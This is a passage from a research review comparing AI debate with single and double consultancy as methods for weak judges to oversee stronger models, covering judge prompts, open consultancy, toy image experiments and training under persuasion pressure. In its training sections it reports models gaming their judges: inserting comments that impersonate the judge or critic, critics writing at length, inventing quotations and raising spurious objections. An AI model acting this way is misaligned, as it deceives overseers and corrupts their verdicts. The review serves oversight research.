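At 60%, a second answer moves the judge almost exactly as far as the critic who agrees with 90% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones, without any criticism. The claim that a second consultant brings no verification signal is therefore too broad, since it holds for the consultant's advocacy but not always for the consultant's answer. The last column is less encouraging. As the number of possible answers grows, agreement becomes stronger evidence, but disagreement is more likely to mean that both answers are wrong. A judge who assumes that one of the two must be right would then often accept a wrong answer.

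Two programs are much harder to compare. Nogueira and colleagues found that C++ programs had an average similarity score of 0.76 when one model wrote both and 0.55 when different models did, so a close resemblance may show little more than common authorship. A judge who can't run the code would have to work out whether the two programs behave alike on every input, which may be as hard as checking one of them. This fits the programming result of Elasky and colleagues, in which a second consultant closed little or none of the gap. An overseer who could run both programs on the same inputs could make part of the comparison, since on a problem with a single correct output any difference proves at least one program wrong. But programs that fail on the same edge cases may still produce matching outputs.

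Nobody has tested two consultants against a critic on the harder set of grid puzzles, so what follows is a prediction from the same formula. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved about 63% of those puzzles. Suppose its errors correlate at 0.5 across runs and the judge accepts a grid only if a second run produces the identical one. The judge's macro-F1 would be about 0.81 if wrong grids matched a quarter of the time and 0.85 if they matched a tenth of the time. Single consultancy scored 0.77 and debate 0.91, so a second consultant might close between a third and two thirds of the gap without any contribution from the arguments. If wrong grids matched 60% of the time, the same rule would do worse than single consultancy.

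### What a critic gains and loses by reading the answer

Reading the proposer's answer lets a critic test it, but it can also make the critic's judgment less independent. Elasky and colleagues found that critics who endorsed wrong grids had mostly adopted the proposer's framing, checking the grid against the proposer's suggested rule instead of deriving the rule from the examples. In a pilot debate on a maths problem about handing out sweets to 25 students, the proposer misread the question and answered 300. The critic checked the arithmetic under the same misreading and declared the derivation sound. A second consultant who had never seen the answer might have read the question differently.

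The critics' prompts advised solving the problem before looking at the proposed answer. A critic that does this has a second answer to compare with the first and, unlike a weak judge, may be able to tell whether two different programs do the same thing. Part of the critics' value probably came from making this comparison for the judge, although the experiments did not separate it from fault-finding.

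The critic's errors must also differ from the judge's. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, had pairs of open models judge the same true and false claims. If two models accept false claims at rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, and their errors have correlation $\rho$, both accept a false claim with probability

$$p_1 p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}.$$

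The average correlation between the models' stated verdicts was 0.25. At that correlation, a critic and a judge that each accept 40% of wrong answers would both accept 22% of them, compared with 16% if their errors were independent.

In every pairing that Elasky and colleagues tested, the critic and the judge came from the same family of models. There is only weak evidence that choosing a critic from another developer would help. Gorbett and colleagues tested cross-family pairing with probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity instead of its words. With one kind of probe, pairing models across families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another kind, the correlation also fell, but the share rose slightly. An overseer would probably gain more from a more accurate critic than from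 one in a different family. Asking the same critic again also adds little. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), ten repeated ratings by one model were worth between one and two independent ones.

### Why opposed sides are different

When two consultants argue for opposite answers, their stances carry no information because the experimenter assigned them, but the judge now only has to decide which case is stronger.

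Signal detection theory, a standard psychological model of judgement under uncertainty, shows how much hearing a second case can help a judge. Suppose that the apparent strength of cases for right answers follows a bell curve, that the strength of cases for wrong answers follows another of the same width, and that the centres of the curves are $d$ standard deviations apart. A judge who hears one case and accepts it if it seems stronger than the midpoint between the centres is right with probability $\Phi(d/2)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A judge who hears a case for each answer and picks the stronger is right with probability $\Phi(d/\sqrt{2})$. The speeches are no different, but the second judge doesn't need to know how strong a case for a right answer ought to be.

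In the reading-comprehension experiment by Arnesen and colleagues, judges scored 68% with a single consultant, which corresponds to a $d$ of about 0.94. For that value, the model predicts 75% with two opposed consultants, which matches the observed score. Applied separately to the easy and hard questions, it predicts 81% and 59%, and the judges scored 82% and 62%. Arnesen and colleagues did not propose this model, and its assumptions are crude, so the close fit is partly luck. Still, the fit shows that comparison alone could plausibly produce the whole gain from the second consultant.

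The model fits ensembled consultancy less well. In principle, comparing two separately stated probabilities should work as well as comparing the cases directly, but the judge scored only 72% from the separate probabilities. Perhaps the judge's stated probabilities are too coarse to preserve small differences between two cases.

All of this assumes that one of the two answers is right, which an overseer, unlike an experimenter, usually can't guarantee. The last column of the table above suggests how often this assumption might fail.

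### What economists found about consulting two experts

Economists studied a similar choice long before AI debate. In *A Model of Expertise* (2001), Vijay Krishna and John Morgan consider a decision maker who must pick a point on a scale, such as the size of a budget, and consults experts who know exactly what the best choice is. Each expert prefers a somewhat higher or lower figure than the decision maker does, and everyone knows in which direction and by how much. The experts face no direct penalty for lying, and the decision maker cannot verify what they say. They speak in turn, so the second has heard the first.

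Under these assumptions, consulting two experts who lean the same way is never better than consulting the less biased of them alone. If the first exaggerates upwards, the second has no reason to correct the exaggeration. When the experts lean in opposite directions, consulting both helps, and adding a round of rebuttal can sometimes reveal the whole truth. The same may apply to consultants, since two who each want their own program accepted both lean towards "right", while two with opposed answers lean in opposite directions.

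The parallel fails in several places, though, most importantly because Krishna and Morgan's experts hear each other. If two experts who both want a higher figure report separately, the decision maker can act on the lower report. Neither then gains by exaggerating alone, so honest reporting can be stable even though both lean the same way. This depends on keeping the experts apart, as does the value of two identical grids. But both experts would gain by exaggerating equally, and two copies of one model might do that without communicating. The theory also assumes that experts never make honest mistakes, whereas the consultants in these experiments often did. And it assumes that the decision maker draws perfect inferences, which a weak judge does not.

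Mathias Dewatripont and Jean Tirole, in *Advocates* (1999), ask instead who will bother to look for evidence. In a simplified version of their model, there may be evidence for each of two causes. Looking for evidence for one cause costs $K$ and succeeds with probability $x$. Nobody can forge evidence, and the employer can base rewards only on the final decision. If evidence is found for only one cause, the decision favours that cause. If it is found for both or neither, the status quo remains.

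Suppose one investigator earns a reward $w$ whenever the decision changes. Searching for one cause changes it with probability $x$, and searching for both changes it with probability $2x(1-x)$. The second search adds only $x(1-2x)$ because the second discovery often cancels the first. With $x = 0.4$, the gain is 0.08, so the reward must be at least $12.5K$, and the expected payment is $6K$ for two searches that cost $K$ each. If $x$ is one half or more, no reward of this kind will make the investigator search for both. Two advocates, each paid only if their own cause wins, are cheaper. With $x = 0.4$, each advocate's search adds $x(1-x) = 0.24$ to their chance of winning, so a reward of about $4.2K$ is enough, and the expected payment to both is $2K$.

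This model suits the reading-comprehension task fairly well, because the judge could see which quotations were genuine. Each advocate only has to find evidence for one side and never has to reply to the other, so the model supports using two opposed consultants as much as it supports debate. It suits the programming task less well, because a consultant can claim that a program handles an input when it doesn't. Dewatripont and Tirole also compare two advocates with one investigator responsible for both sides, whereas in single consultancy one advocate argues one side and nobody argues the other. The nearer equivalent of their investigator is one language model that presents the best case for each answer, as in the study by Recchia and colleagues. A language model prompted to do that has no fee at stake and will write both cases when asked, so the economic reason for hiring two advocates applies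 only if training rewards the language model for the judge's decision.

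## How the judge and the single-consultant baseline set the size of the gap

Two experiments can give different estimates of how much of the gap a second consultant closes because they start with gaps of different sizes. The gap is measured from the score under single consultancy, which depends heavily on who judges, what instructions the judge gets and how often the consultant is right. Elasky and colleagues measured the judge's effect on this score by collecting new verdicts on the same speeches.

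### The same speeches, judged again

In the larger Qwen pairing, Qwen3.5-122B argued and Qwen3.5-35B judged, and debate led single consultancy by 14.0 points. A further experiment with this pairing kept every solution, stance and speech for about 975 programming problems and reran only the verdict, using a simpler judge prompt, a stronger judge, or both. The stronger judge was Qwen3.5-122B, the same model that had argued.

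| Judge and prompt | Solution alone | Single consultancy | Opening-only debate | Full debate | Debate's lead over consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35B, original prompt | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.846 | 0.833 | 14.0 points |
| 35B, simpler prompt | 0.746 | 0.774 | 0.847 | 0.847 | 7.3 |
| 122B, original prompt | 0.801 | 0.805 | 0.847 | 0.837 | 3.3 |
| 122B, simpler prompt | 0.788 | 0.820 | 0.846 | 0.839 | 1.9 |

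The last lead is not statistically significant ($p = 0.12$). Debate's score stayed between 0.833 and 0.847 while single consultancy rose from 0.692 to 0.820, so the gap fell to about a seventh of its original size.

A likely reason is that the judges mostly followed the critic in debates, which kept the debate score near the critic's 0.86, while the single-consultancy score depended on how many faults a judge could find alone.

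That account doesn't explain the whole gain, though. When Qwen3.5-122B judges, the critic is the same model and should have no advantage in skill. Yet reading the critic's first stance still raised the judge's score by 4.6 points with the original prompt and 5.7 with the simpler one, compared with seeing only the solution. Some of this may come from checking twice, since two runs of one model can notice different faults. If so, a second verdict from the same judge might help as much as a critic, and the gain would come from extra computation. But the researchers gave the critic and judge different instructions, so the two runs had slightly different tasks.

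Debate is meant for judges who are weaker than the speakers, so a small gap with an equally strong judge doesn't count against it. The effect of the prompt is harder to dismiss, because any overseer would use the better prompt, and it halved debate's lead with the same weak judge. Elasky and colleagues therefore treat 7.3 points as the sounder estimate for this pairing. They did not rerun the grid puzzles, where debate led by 14.0 and 15.7 points, with a simpler prompt.

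The simpler prompt no longer told the judge to trace the program through an example, to treat the proposer's defence as biased, to name a concrete failing input before rejecting a program, or to lean towards acceptance when in doubt. The researchers dropped these instructions because, after the later speeches in full debates, the judge sometimes invented a counterexample with bad arithmetic and used it to reject a program that both debaters had endorsed. They expected the change to help debate, but it helped single consultancy instead, by 8.2 points.

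They attribute the improvement to removing sceptical instructions that had led the judge to overrule correct programs, but this can't explain all of it. Under the original prompt, the judge in single consultancy wrongly rejected a program on only about 3.5% of problems and wrongly accepted one on 16.0%. Eliminating every wrongful rejection would have raised the score to about 0.73, but the simpler prompt raised it to 0.77. The judge must also have accepted fewer faulty programs, perhaps because it no longer had to find a failing input or give the program the benefit of the doubt.

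With gpt-oss-20B as the judge, the same switch to simpler instructions lowered the score in all four protocols, by between 2.4 and 6.9 points. Debate went from 1.4 points ahead of consultancy to 1.6 points behind, though neither difference was significant. Part of the drop came from verdicts that the researchers' software could not read. In debates, their share rose from under 1% to 13%, apparently because the longer instructions had also helped this judge format its answers.

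### What this does to the two-consultant result

Elasky and colleagues ran their two-consultant control with the 35B judge and one family of prompts. For the larger Qwen pairing, the prompt seems to have been the original or very close to it, since single consultancy scored 0.695 in that comparison and 0.692 in the main experiment. Adding a second consultant raised the score by 2.1 points, while rewording the judge's instructions raised it by about four times as much. A judge that had the simpler prompt and saw only the solution scored 0.746, compared with 0.717 for a judge with two consultants.

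The prompt may also have worked against the second consultant. A judge told to treat a proposer's defence as biased has a reason to discount most of what another consultant provides. With plainer instructions, the second consultant might have added more than 2.1 points. It might also have added less, because fewer of the judge's mistakes would have been left to correct. Only a rerun could settle this, and it would take little work because the speeches already exist.

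The finding that a second consultant closes 15% of the gap is therefore specific to one judge with one set of instructions. With the 122B judge, the whole gap is 3.3 points, and the confidence interval on the second consultant's gain is wider than that. Debate's score is a steadier target than the gap. To match it, two consultants would have to bring the judge's score to about 0.84.

### A consultant who has to be wrong half the time

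The judge is only half of the baseline. The other half is the consultant, and here researchers have disagreed since 2024 about whether the experimenter should choose the consultant's answer. Let $p$ be the share of questions on which the consultant defends the right answer. With $a$ and $b$ again the judge's chances of siding with a right and a wrong consultant, the judge's accuracy is

$$p\,a + (1-p)(1-b).$$

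A judge who always believes the consultant scores exactly $p$, which is 50% under assigned consultancy. If the consultant chooses which answer to defend and is right 84% of the time, the same judge scores 84%.

*Open consultancy* (Fabien Roger, 2024) argues for letting the consultant choose which answer to defend. Roger argues that an overseer can allow this even when the model might be scheming, that is, pursuing its own aims while appearing to cooperate, provided that training rewards the model for being as convincing as possible. The model then has an incentive to pick the answer it can defend best, and the hope is that this is usually the true one. If that works, a consultant who must argue for a falsehood half the time is too weak a baseline for debate, because nobody would use one when a better single-speaker method was available.

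Akbir Khan, whose own 2024 experiments had used assigned consultants, objected that the hope has no basis when only one side speaks. Khan could write a plausible argument that the square root of 3 is rational and another that it is irrational, and a judge who wasn't a mathematician would accept either. In a debate, the judge compares the two and can accept only one. This is a good objection to relying on a single consultant, but it doesn't favour debate over two consultants, because a judge can also compare two proofs written independently. Roger conceded that debate would probably work better for very capable models, because arguments often interact, and thought that only experiments could show when this starts to matter.

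Julian Michael, who had helped to introduce assigned consultancy, replied that nobody meant it as a practical method. The even split was meant to make supervision methods comparable. If a model is right 90% of the time, a judge can score 90% by deferring to it without supervising anything, which isn't possible in a debate between two assigned answers. Starting every judge from even odds prevents this and makes it easier to see how much information each method supplies. Michael thought open consultancy should be compared with an open form of debate, in which a trained model defends the answer it expects to win with against the next most promising one.

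Michael's defence is sound for measuring how much a judge learns, but it creates a difficulty for the two-consultant control. When a judge has one assigned consultant, half the time nobody argues for the right answer. Adding a second consultant with the opposite answer ensures that somebody always does, so part of the second consultant's contribution is to remove a handicap that the experimenters built in.

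This probably didn't inflate the result of Arnesen and colleagues, in which a second consultant closed seven points of a nine-point gap, because their retrained judge was not gullible. By the end of training, $a$ was about 68% and $b$ about 32%. When $a = 1 - b$, the share $p$ drops out of the formula, so an open consultant would also have left that judge at about 68%. At the start of training, when the judge was too sceptical, an open consultant who was right on 66% of questions would have done slightly worse than an assigned one. These estimates assume that the judge would have treated self-chosen answers the same way as assigned ones, but they suggest that Roger's objection matters most for judges who trust too easily.

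### When the consultant chooses

In their 2024 study, Kenton and colleagues acknowledged that the even split probably made consultancy a weak baseline, and they tried the alternative. Gemini 1.5 Pro did the arguing, and the judges ranged from the small Gemma 7B to Gemini 1.5 Pro. The researchers asked Gemini 1.5 Pro each question directly, then kept only the existing consultancies in which it had argued for the answer it gave. Its direct answers were right on 88% of the questions with a source text hidden from the judge, 84% of the other text questions and 71% of the questions about images. For open debate, they labelled the debater assigned the model's direct answer as the protagonist in each existing debate.

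The change of rules barely changed the debate score, since the debates were the same. The consultancy score did change, because most of the consultancies for wrong answers dropped out. Debate had beaten assigned consultancy on all nine tasks, but it lost to open consultancy on the tasks with hidden text. On the other tasks, debate tied with open consultancy when Gemini 1.5 Pro was the judge and lost to it when weaker models judged.

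An error in the first version had obscured this. Roger commented on Kenton and colleagues' online summary that the weaker judges would apparently have scored higher by just believing the consultant, which prompted them to look for a bug. They had selected consultancies by the answer the weak judge's model gave instead of the consultant's. With the right filter, weak judges' accuracy under open consultancy rose to about that of the consultant's own answers, higher than under open debate. The published paper appears to contain the correction, since it describes the right filter and reports the same advantage for open consultancy with weaker judges.

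However, overall accuracy overstates how well open consultancy works. Kenton and colleagues found that judges were about equally convinced by consultants who had chosen correctly and those who had not, so the judges' accuracy mostly reflected the consultant's own. Judges noticed wrong choices far more often in a debate, but they also doubted some right answers. Roger was not surprised, and described open consultancy as a way to extract what a model believes, not to catch its mistakes. That may be enough for an overseer who trusts the model's knowledge and doubts only its honesty, but an overseer who needs to find the model's errors has a better reason to want a debate, or at least a case for the other answer.

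The 14-point lead that Elasky and colleagues first reported was over an open consultant, and macro-F1 does not flatter a judge who accepts everything.

### People as judges

The size of the gap varies just as much with human judges. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 68 people to judge claims about COVID-19, half with mainstream views on the pandemic and half with sceptical ones. GPT-4o argued from reference sources over three rounds, and the judges could ask questions. Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% over 448 debate sessions, and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% over 448 sessions with a single assigned consultant.

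The ten-point gap is an average over two groups of people. It was 15.2 points among those with mainstream views and 4.7 among the sceptics, though the sceptics' gap could be due to chance. Again, the difference came mostly from the baseline. The two groups reached 71.1% and 69.0% accuracy after debate, but 55.9% and 64.3% after consultancy. People with mainstream views switched from the right answer to the wrong one in 22.9% of consultancies and 8.6% of debates. When the small model Qwen2.5-7B judged the same kind of session, the gap was 19.0 points.

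The consultant in this study was wrong half the time by design, but the results allow a rough estimate of how an open consultant would have done. People finished with the right answer in 84% of the 218 sessions with a correct consultant and 37% of the 230 with a mistaken one. With these figures in the formula, single consultancy would have equalled debate's 70.1% if the consultant had been right on about 70% of the claims. GPT-4o, with the sources in front of it, might well be right that often. The estimate favours consultancy in one respect, because the claims a model gets wrong by itself are likely to be harder for people too.

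Carro and colleagues also used an assigned consultant. Their finding that people improve through debate rests mainly on the change from each person's first answer, which was significant in the debate group. Debate's nine-point lead in final accuracy is less certain. The percentages imply groups of about 92 and 80 people, so the true gap could be anywhere from 6 points in consultancy's favour to 24 in debate's.

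The study gives even less evidence about the gap for model judges, because it tested many of them on debates but only Claude Sonnet 4 on consultancies. That judge scored 76.6% after consultancies, about two points below its score after debates. The researchers then told the same judge to start from a particular belief about the topic. It scored 93% after debate and 75% after consultancy when that belief was true, and 8% after debate and 21% after consultancy when it was false. Changing only the judge's starting belief therefore moved the gap from 18 points in debate's favour to 13 points against it. Carro and colleagues suspect that debate helps most when it supplies facts the judge lacks. The people they recruited knew little about the topics, whereas the facts were probably in the models' training data.

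Neither of these studies included two separate consultants. With human judges, the closest thing to that control is the first study by Recchia and colleagues, in which half the participants read a chatbot's arguments for both answers before questioning it. Each participant faced four questions, and the chatbot's own answer was right on exactly three of them.

People began at 55% accuracy, barely above chance. Those who only talked to the chatbot reached 69%, significantly worse than the 75% they would have scored by always accepting its answer. Those who had also read both arguments reached 73%, which was not significantly different from 75%. The odds people gave the chatbot's answer typically rose about fivefold without the arguments and about threefold with them. Unlike in the experiments by Kenton and colleagues, this extra caution did not clearly reduce accuracy on the questions the chatbot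 got right.

This setup is only a loose version of double consultancy. The arguments were short and fixed, and everyone then talked with a single model, which gave the judge a chance to look for flaws in its answers as an opposing debater would. In 72 conversations, people reached the right answer even though the chatbot's first answer was wrong. In 40 of those, they had caught the chatbot contradicting itself, pieced the answer together from several replies, or both.

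A second study by the same team shows how hard an open consultant is to beat when it is usually right. In it, 106 freelancers each worked through 48 questions. For each one, they read an answer from GPT-4, which was correct 75% of the time, and then researched it online for about 20 minutes. Half of the freelancers also received a list of points to check, written by GPT-4. Those with the list scored 73% and those without it scored 74%, about the same as if they had accepted every answer from GPT-4.

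Recchia and colleagues never had the speakers reply to each other, so their study doesn't show what a debate would have added to the two arguments. Their four-point gain from a second argument isn't comparable to the ten-point gain that Rahman and colleagues found for debate, because Recchia's chatbot was right three times out of four and Rahman's consultant only about half the time.

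## Whether the comparison changes when speakers are optimised to persuade

Most of the experiments on two consultants used models that had not been trained to persuade the judge. Kenton and colleagues acknowledged in 2024 that their comparison of debate and consultancy had a similar limit and gave no direct evidence about debate as a training method. Using a judge's verdicts as rewards pushes the speakers towards whatever the judge accepts, and the ranking of the protocols may change as the speakers get better at persuading the judge.

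A consultant trained to persuade can learn to give better answers or to exploit weaknesses in the judge. In the 2026 mathematics experiments by Kenton and colleagues, the model that trained without a critic began to add comments to its solutions that impersonated the judge or a critic. About 90% of its solutions contained such comments by 30% of the way through training, and almost all did by 60%. Meanwhile, the judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500. A second consultant trained on the same rewards would probably learn the same trick, and the judge would then read two fake endorsements. In a debate, an opponent who can read the solution gains by exposing the trick. This is the main reason to expect debate to do better relative to two consultants as training continues, and a control with untrained speakers can't test it.

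### Two ways to vary the pressure

One way to optimise a speaker to persuade is best-of-N selection, which produced the best-of-four speeches. A scorer keeps the most persuasive of N drafts, so a larger N means more optimisation pressure. Another way is quantilization, which ranks the options by how well they would do with the judge and then chooses at random from the top fraction $q$. When $q$ is 1, the speaker chooses at random from all the options. As $q$ shrinks, the speaker gets closer to always choosing the most persuasive one.

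A quantilizer, which draws at random from the top fraction $q$ of options, can make any option at most $1/q$ times as likely as it was before. Suppose one piece of evidence in 10,000 fools the judge completely. A speaker who always takes the top option will use it every time, while a speaker who draws from the top 1% will use it at most 1% of the time. Similarly, best-of-N can make any option at most N times as likely. Training has no such cap, and it can make a model nearly always do something it almost never did before, such as impersonating the judge.

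Khan and colleagues used best-of-N selection to produce speakers of varying persuasiveness. Judges became more accurate as debaters grew more persuasive and less accurate as consultants did, because selection helped consultants with wrong answers more than those with right ones. But their judge was easy to exploit and, according to the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, accepted the consultant's answer about 90% of the time. When Arnesen and colleagues used a retrained judge, more persuasive consultants no longer lowered accuracy. The harm from persuasive consultants therefore seems to depend partly on how easily the judge is fooled.

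### Four cells of an image

Experiments from August 2026 varied the pressure to persuade and the judge, using a toy task adapted from the 2018 paper by Irving, Christiano and Amodei. The researchers divided each picture into 36 cells and showed only four to the judge, a small image classifier that chose among ten classes, such as the ten digits. A consultant, who saw the whole picture, named a class and revealed four cells to support it. In a two-turn debate, the first speaker named a class and revealed two cells, then an opponent revealed two more to make the judge doubt that class. In a four-turn debate, the two speakers took turns revealing one cell at a time.

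The speakers are search procedures that test possible choices on the judge, so the judge gets evidence but no arguments. They name whichever class will score best, whether or not it is correct. In principle, a helper that always revealed the four most useful cells could bring the judge within 2.3 points of a classifier that sees the whole image.

In one set of runs, the judge learned from random sets of four cells and then stayed frozen while the speakers searched for ways to persuade it. The table shows how often the first speaker named the right class. Whitening removes the simplest statistical differences between classes, which makes the pictures harder to classify from averages.

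| Pictures | No selection ability | Consultancy, full strength | Two-turn debate, full strength | Classifier that sees everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 93.5% | 90.4% | 95.3% | 99.2% |
| Digits, whitened | 94.7% | 72.0% | 93.0% | 99.7% |
| Clothing | 79.4% | 72.6% | 79.5% | 90.5% |
| Clothing, whitened | 72.5% | 50.6% | 73.3% | 97.0% |
| Photographs | 49.1% | 40.9% | 47.8% | 70.9% |
| Photographs, whitened | 44.4% | 31.5% | 40.3% | 69.6% |

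A speaker with no selection ability reveals cells at random and names the class that the judge favours on average over all 58,905 possible sets of four cells. As speakers moved from quantilization to full optimisation, consultancy's accuracy fell on all six datasets, by 3.1 to 22.8 points. Debate's accuracy changed much less, ending between 4.0 points below and 1.8 points above its starting level. Under full optimisation, debate was 4.8 to 22.9 points more accurate than consultancy.

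However, debate hardly improved on random evidence. Even when two equally strong speakers debated at the best strength for each dataset, debate beat consultancy with no selection ability by at most 2.9 points, and by less than one point on four of the six datasets. The researchers conclude that the opponent acted mostly as a regulariser, keeping the first speaker away from the rare sets of cells that fool the judge. They found little sign of the advantage that complexity theory predicts.

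The judge's own accuracy, however, rose as the consultant grew stronger on five of the six datasets, peaked 78% to 95% of the way to full strength, and then fell. A moderately strong consultant picked cells that helped the judge identify the right class, but a very strong one picked cells that misled it. With each protocol at its best strength, the judge was more accurate under consultancy than under debate on four of the six datasets.

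### When the judge learns too

In the other set of runs, the judge kept training on the cells that its own protocol produced, with the true class as the target, so it could learn that a speaker had picked the evidence to persuade it. Every protocol had the same budget of 1,296 judge evaluations per picture. The consultant tried 1,296 random sets of four cells. Two-turn debate tried 36 pairs of cells for the first speaker and 36 replies to each (36 × 36), and four-turn debate tried six cells at each of four turns (6⁴).

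This match is closer than in most language-model experiments, but it isn't exact. Some combinations came up twice, so distinct evaluations made up 99% of the budget for consultancy, 97% for two-turn debate and 91% for four-turn debate. In some versions of debate the opponent also names a class, so the judge has to score 100 combinations of classes for each set of cells instead of ten.

The researchers also built shuffled controls, in which the judge saw the four cells from a debate without knowing who had revealed each one. If a judge does as well with these as with the original debates, it gains little from the adversarial structure. The next table gives the judge's accuracy when it could see the class the speaker had named. The ranges cover three scoring rules for the opponent.

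| Protocol | Digits | Clothing, whitened |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 94.4% | 75.5% |
| Two-turn debate | 93.3–94.1% | 75.3–76.1% |
| Two-turn debate, shuffled | 93.3–94.1% | 74.3–75.9% |
| Four-turn debate | 88.3–88.9% | 65.5–67.5% |
| Four-turn debate, shuffled | 87.6–88.1% | 66.0–67.9% |

Two-turn debate and consultancy were about equal, but four-turn debate was 5.5 to 10 points worse. The researchers had no clear explanation. The limited search may be the cause, since a speaker who tries only six cells at a time will often miss the best one. Against the frozen judge, where the speakers searched every possible play, four-turn debate did as well as two-turn debate.

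The judge's accuracy almost exactly matched the first speaker's, because the judge had learned to adopt the speaker's claim nearly every time. The speaker still could not lie freely, because training penalised the judge for believing false claims, and the judge learned to give them lower scores when the cells indicated they were false. The speaker therefore did best by naming a class the judge would accept.

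Knowing who had revealed which cell helped the judge much more when it couldn't see the claim. On digits, with an opponent that only attacked, the judge scored 92.3% in two-turn debate and 87.0% when the cells were shuffled to hide who had revealed them. In four-turn debate, the scores were 85.2% and 73.7%. But the judge scored 95.8% in consultancy, so this knowledge only reduced debate's disadvantage. The judge may have used it mainly to work out which class the first speaker was defending.

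One scoring rule failed when both speakers named the same class. The opponent had to name a class immediately after the first speaker, and its reward was the judge's score for its own class minus the score for the first speaker's. When the first speaker's class was too strong to beat, the opponent named the same one, which made the difference zero whatever the cells showed. Neither speaker then had a reason to reveal anything useful, and a judge who couldn't see the claims scored only 58%. Letting the opponent wait to name its class until all the cells were visible largely fixed this. The same danger applies to language models that may choose the same answer.

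More search made the consultant less accurate against a frozen judge, but an additional set of runs found the opposite when the judge trained alongside the consultant. In those runs, on whitened clothing, accuracy rose from 73.6% to 76.6% when the consultant searched 1,296 sets of cells instead of 324. Optimisation is therefore not harmful in itself, provided the judge can learn from its mistakes. But this judge learned from the true class of every picture, and an overseer doesn't have the correct answers to the questions that make oversight necessary.

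The task also makes random evidence unusually useful. The judge's best guess, averaged over many random sets of cells, is usually right, whereas random lines from a book would rarely answer a question about its plot. The speakers also can't make arguments, so they can't do any of the judge's thinking. When the researchers let speakers attach a one-bit symbol to each cell, the speakers mostly used it to repeat the class they had named, and accuracy barely changed. The researchers suspect that arguments help most when the judge lacks computation rather than evidence.

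These experiments had no second consultant, so they don't directly test double consultancy. They do show that an overseer can get most of debate's protection without an opponent by averaging the judge's opinion over evidence that nobody optimised.

### Best-of-N self-play with language models

Arcadia Alignment used best-of-N to imitate debate training in July 2026. From each question's pool of solutions, critiques and rebuttals, its researchers calculated what would happen if each side kept the ones that did best with the judge. If a pool holds $N$ solutions, ranked from 1 for the least persuasive to $N$ for the most, best-of-$n$ selects the one with rank $r$ with probability

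$$\left(\frac{r}{N}\right)^n - \left(\frac{r-1}{N}\right)^n.$$

The researchers could therefore vary the optimisation pressure without generating anything new. With 50 solutions, the most persuasive one has a 2% chance of selection at $n=1$, 18% at $n=10$ and 33% at $n=20$. For critics, they reversed the ranking to favour critiques that lowered the judge's score. For the proposer, they then favoured solutions that still scored well against those critiques.

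In the baseline without a critic, more selection on ten programming problems made the judge more confident in the chosen programs, but those programs were less likely to be correct. Adding a critic reversed the decline in correctness. On grid puzzles, selection by the judge alone raised accuracy by about 20 points, so whether selection exploited this judge's errors depended on the task.

The researchers measured the accuracy of the selected solutions rather than the accuracy of the judge. They argue that training can work without the judge becoming more accurate, as long as it scores correct solutions higher on average. The only comparison that tried to equalise computation gave the lone proposer a longer thinking budget.

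An ordinary critique helped about as much as one optimised by picking the most damaging of ten. A follow-up analysis used the same number of critiques in two ways, either averaging the judge's scores over all of them or taking only the most damaging. Averaging accounted for a large gain and adversarial selection for very little, except on programming problems with a rebuttal round. Some of the benefit therefore came from repeated sampling, which is the kind of effect the two-consultant control is meant to test for. But these samples were critiques of the proposer's solution, which a second consultant would not have read.

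One published example suggests why a more persuasive critique isn't always a better one. A program was supposed to calculate the average number of random steps needed to visit every point of a tree-shaped network, but it used a formula that happened to fit the sample case. Two critiques tested it on a centre with two points attached, where the formula gives 6. One critique also got 6 and found no error, and the judge gave the program a 59% chance of being right. The other got 4, called the formula wrong, and lowered the judge's estimate to zero. The correct value is 5, since the first step from the centre always reaches one of the outer points and reaching the other takes four more on average. The winning critique was right that the program failed on this case, but its own calculation was also wrong.

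The main analysis covered only 28 questions, and the judge had to answer with a single word, although letting it reason on the programming problems changed the results little. Best-of-N is also a much weaker form of optimisation than training, so the null result on critics may not hold there. The researchers suggest that optimising the critic might help once the proposer has learned to exploit an ordinary critic.

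### Full training

When Kenton and colleagues at DeepMind tried critics that did not learn alongside the proposer, preliminary runs did no better than training without a critic, and sometimes did worse. They concluded that the critic has to train too. In their commentary, they hypothesise that strong optimisation against any fixed source of reward will eventually find its flaws, however intelligent the judge, unless something in the process prevents it.

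Training can also teach the critic to exploit the judge. Without a word limit, the critic learned to write at length, won almost every debate, and caused the proposer's accuracy to collapse. With a limit of 50 to 150 words, training was stable, but critics still used capital letters and announced catastrophic flaws. When the judge was weaker, they routinely invented quotations. An opponent can expose an exploit, but the judge must then guard against the opponent too.

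The debate model wasn't trained under quite the same pressure as the baseline, either. To keep training stable, the researchers cut its learning rate to a quarter, and only about half of each batch trained it to write solutions. At any given step, it had therefore probably moved less far towards pleasing the judge. This could partly explain why its judge stayed reliable for longer, but it less obviously explains debate's higher peak accuracy.

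The same study trained a model in a setup close to a two-consultant control. The judge compared two solutions from separate runs, and the one it judged better earned a reward of 1 while the other earned 0. Neither run could see the other, and the researchers matched the number of judgements to that of a single-solution baseline. The model learned to exploit the judge faster than it did with one solution at a time, because the judge also preferred solutions for reasons other than correctness. The researchers had hoped that a correct solution would make a wrong one beside it less convincing.

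This counts against double consultancy with own answers. One reason to expect it is that two runs of one model are often both right or both wrong. The judge must then choose on style or presentation, and training rewards whatever the judge happens to like. Assigning the speakers opposing sides avoids this problem, which may be why training for one-turn debates worked for Arnesen and colleagues. However, the DeepMind test was only preliminary, and the researchers didn't study what the model had learned.

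Concurrent training experiments, which Kenton and colleagues discuss, also included a single-speaker baseline, but used an easier set of mathematics problems and a much weaker judge. With this judge, the proposer's solutions became more accurate under debate than under consultancy, but the verdicts got worse: the critic learned to attack correct solutions with spurious objections, and the judge increasingly rejected those solutions. With a judge as capable as the speakers, the results of debate and consultancy were hard to tell apart. Each comparison rests on a single random seed.

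### More information or more resistance

"Debate beats consultancy" can therefore mean that debate tells the judge more at a given cost, or that it resists exploitation better under the same pressure. Let $A_D(k)$ and $A_C(k)$ be the accuracy of debate and consultancy when the speakers are under pressure $k$. At a fixed $k$ and equal cost, the information claim is that

$$A_D(k) > A_C(k).$$

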